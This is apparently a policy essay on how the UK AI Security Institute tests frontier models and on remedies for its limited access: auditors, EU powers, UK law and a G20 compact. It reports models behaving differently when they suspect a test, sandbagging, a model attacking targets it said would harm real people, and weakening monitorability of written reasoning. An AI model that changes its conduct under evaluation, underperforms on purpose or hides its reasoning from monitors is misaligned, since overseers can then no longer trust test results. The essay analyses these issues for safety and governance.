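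By late 2026, models were usually considering whether they were being tested, at least in some settings. In one pre-release test by the institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The figure does not measure whether the model changed its behavior.

Anthropic's own figure is closer to what a tester needs to know. Using tools that read a model's internal activity, the company judged that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the company gave little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed, or by how much. Without that estimate, a reader can't correct the safety results for the effect of test awareness.

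How much a model's awareness of being tested undermines a test depends on what the test measures. If a model completes a 20-hour attack, it has the ability to do so, whether or not it thought it was being tested. Awareness could spoil such a test if the model deliberately did badly, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute had found that models could sometimes do this when told to, but had no evidence of them trying it unprompted. Awareness is a much bigger problem for tests of how a model chooses to behave, because good behaviour may be a response to the test.

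In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise testers not to excuse bad behaviour in a test on the grounds that the model appeared to think nothing was real. When they recreated the July accident in simulation, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons for thinking so were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

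Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in this kind of test, and XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the models were aware of the test.

Reading the reasoning that a model writes as it works is becoming a less dependable way for testers to settle such questions. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, reports that several properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving system are weakening. The technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated". If a model's written reasoning stops showing whether it suspects a test, testers will find it harder even to measure the problem.

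### Competing remedies

The simplest remedy is a bigger institute. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the UK must "retain, resource and constantly refresh" its abilities at the frontier. More money would directly help with longer tasks, larger token budgets and staff pay. It would not give the institute more time with a model or any information about training, because developers decide both.

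In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) would rather build up private auditors, both companies and non-profits, so that nobody has to rely entirely on governments for expertise and speed. These auditors would see much more than the institute does, including model internals, training processes and internal records, and could interview staff. They would examine the whole company, including its use of unreleased models, which partly answers Hobbhahn's concern.

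The proposal grades audits on four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. The second, which is the near-term goal for leading developers, gives auditors deeper access and relies less on what the company tells them. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.

Companies usually pay their own auditors and may shop around for lenient ones. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this and propose disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit, and an official body, with government-approved standards, to audit the auditors. So the state would still need some in-house expertise. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test models, including METR and Apollo Research, and would stand to gain from its proposals.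 But the paper is right that outsiders, including the institute, need to see more than the finished model.

Legal powers would be the most direct way to give testers access. The EU's AI Act has given the European Commission such powers since 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. After four months, it is too early to say whether testers get better information when developers are forced to cooperate than when they agree to.

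The UK has no equivalent, and two parliamentary committees called for new law in autumn 2026. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) called for an AI bill and a single regulator able to enforce it. The committee was mostly concerned with discrimination, privacy and redress for people harmed by AI systems. The business committee's November report is more relevant to the institute. It found that British law lacks, among other things, powers to access models, independent checks on developers' safety claims, and the power to stop a release. It also noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

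The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also pointed out that British law can only do so much, because American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models. A company might respond to a strict British law by launching elsewhere first, and the institute could then see a model later than it does now. The EU has more leverage because it can close off a larger market.

Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, has emphasised defence. In September he said that "testing is good but clearly insufficient" (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*). Defences work even against models that no tester has seen, which matters because dangerous abilities spread. In a mid-2026 comparison, AISI found that leading open-weight models had roughly the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Even if a closed model is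 tested perfectly, anyone may therefore be able to download something similar within months.

After the Mythos test, the institute recommended the ordinary good practices of installing security updates, controlling who can log in, and keeping records. But its ranges had no active defenders, so it could not say how well a properly defended network would resist an attack. It plans to build ranges that can measure this.

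On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree that humans will always keep control of AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) from the Prime Minister's Office. Britain will pursue this agreement through its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the proposed "Manchester Compact" would cover human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. Burnham indicated that these principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill.

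The day before, the institute's leaders had told him in a letter that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend, according to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026). They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems.

An international agreement could reach the American and Chinese developers that a British law might not, which is a good reason to seek one. But agreed principles alone would not give a tester the right to see a model, and Stan reports that the White House has warned G20 members against new global rules. Delay is also a problem, because if the G20 takes until late 2027 to agree and METR's trend continues, the models the institute is asking to see by then will be able to complete tasks about ten times as long as today's models can.
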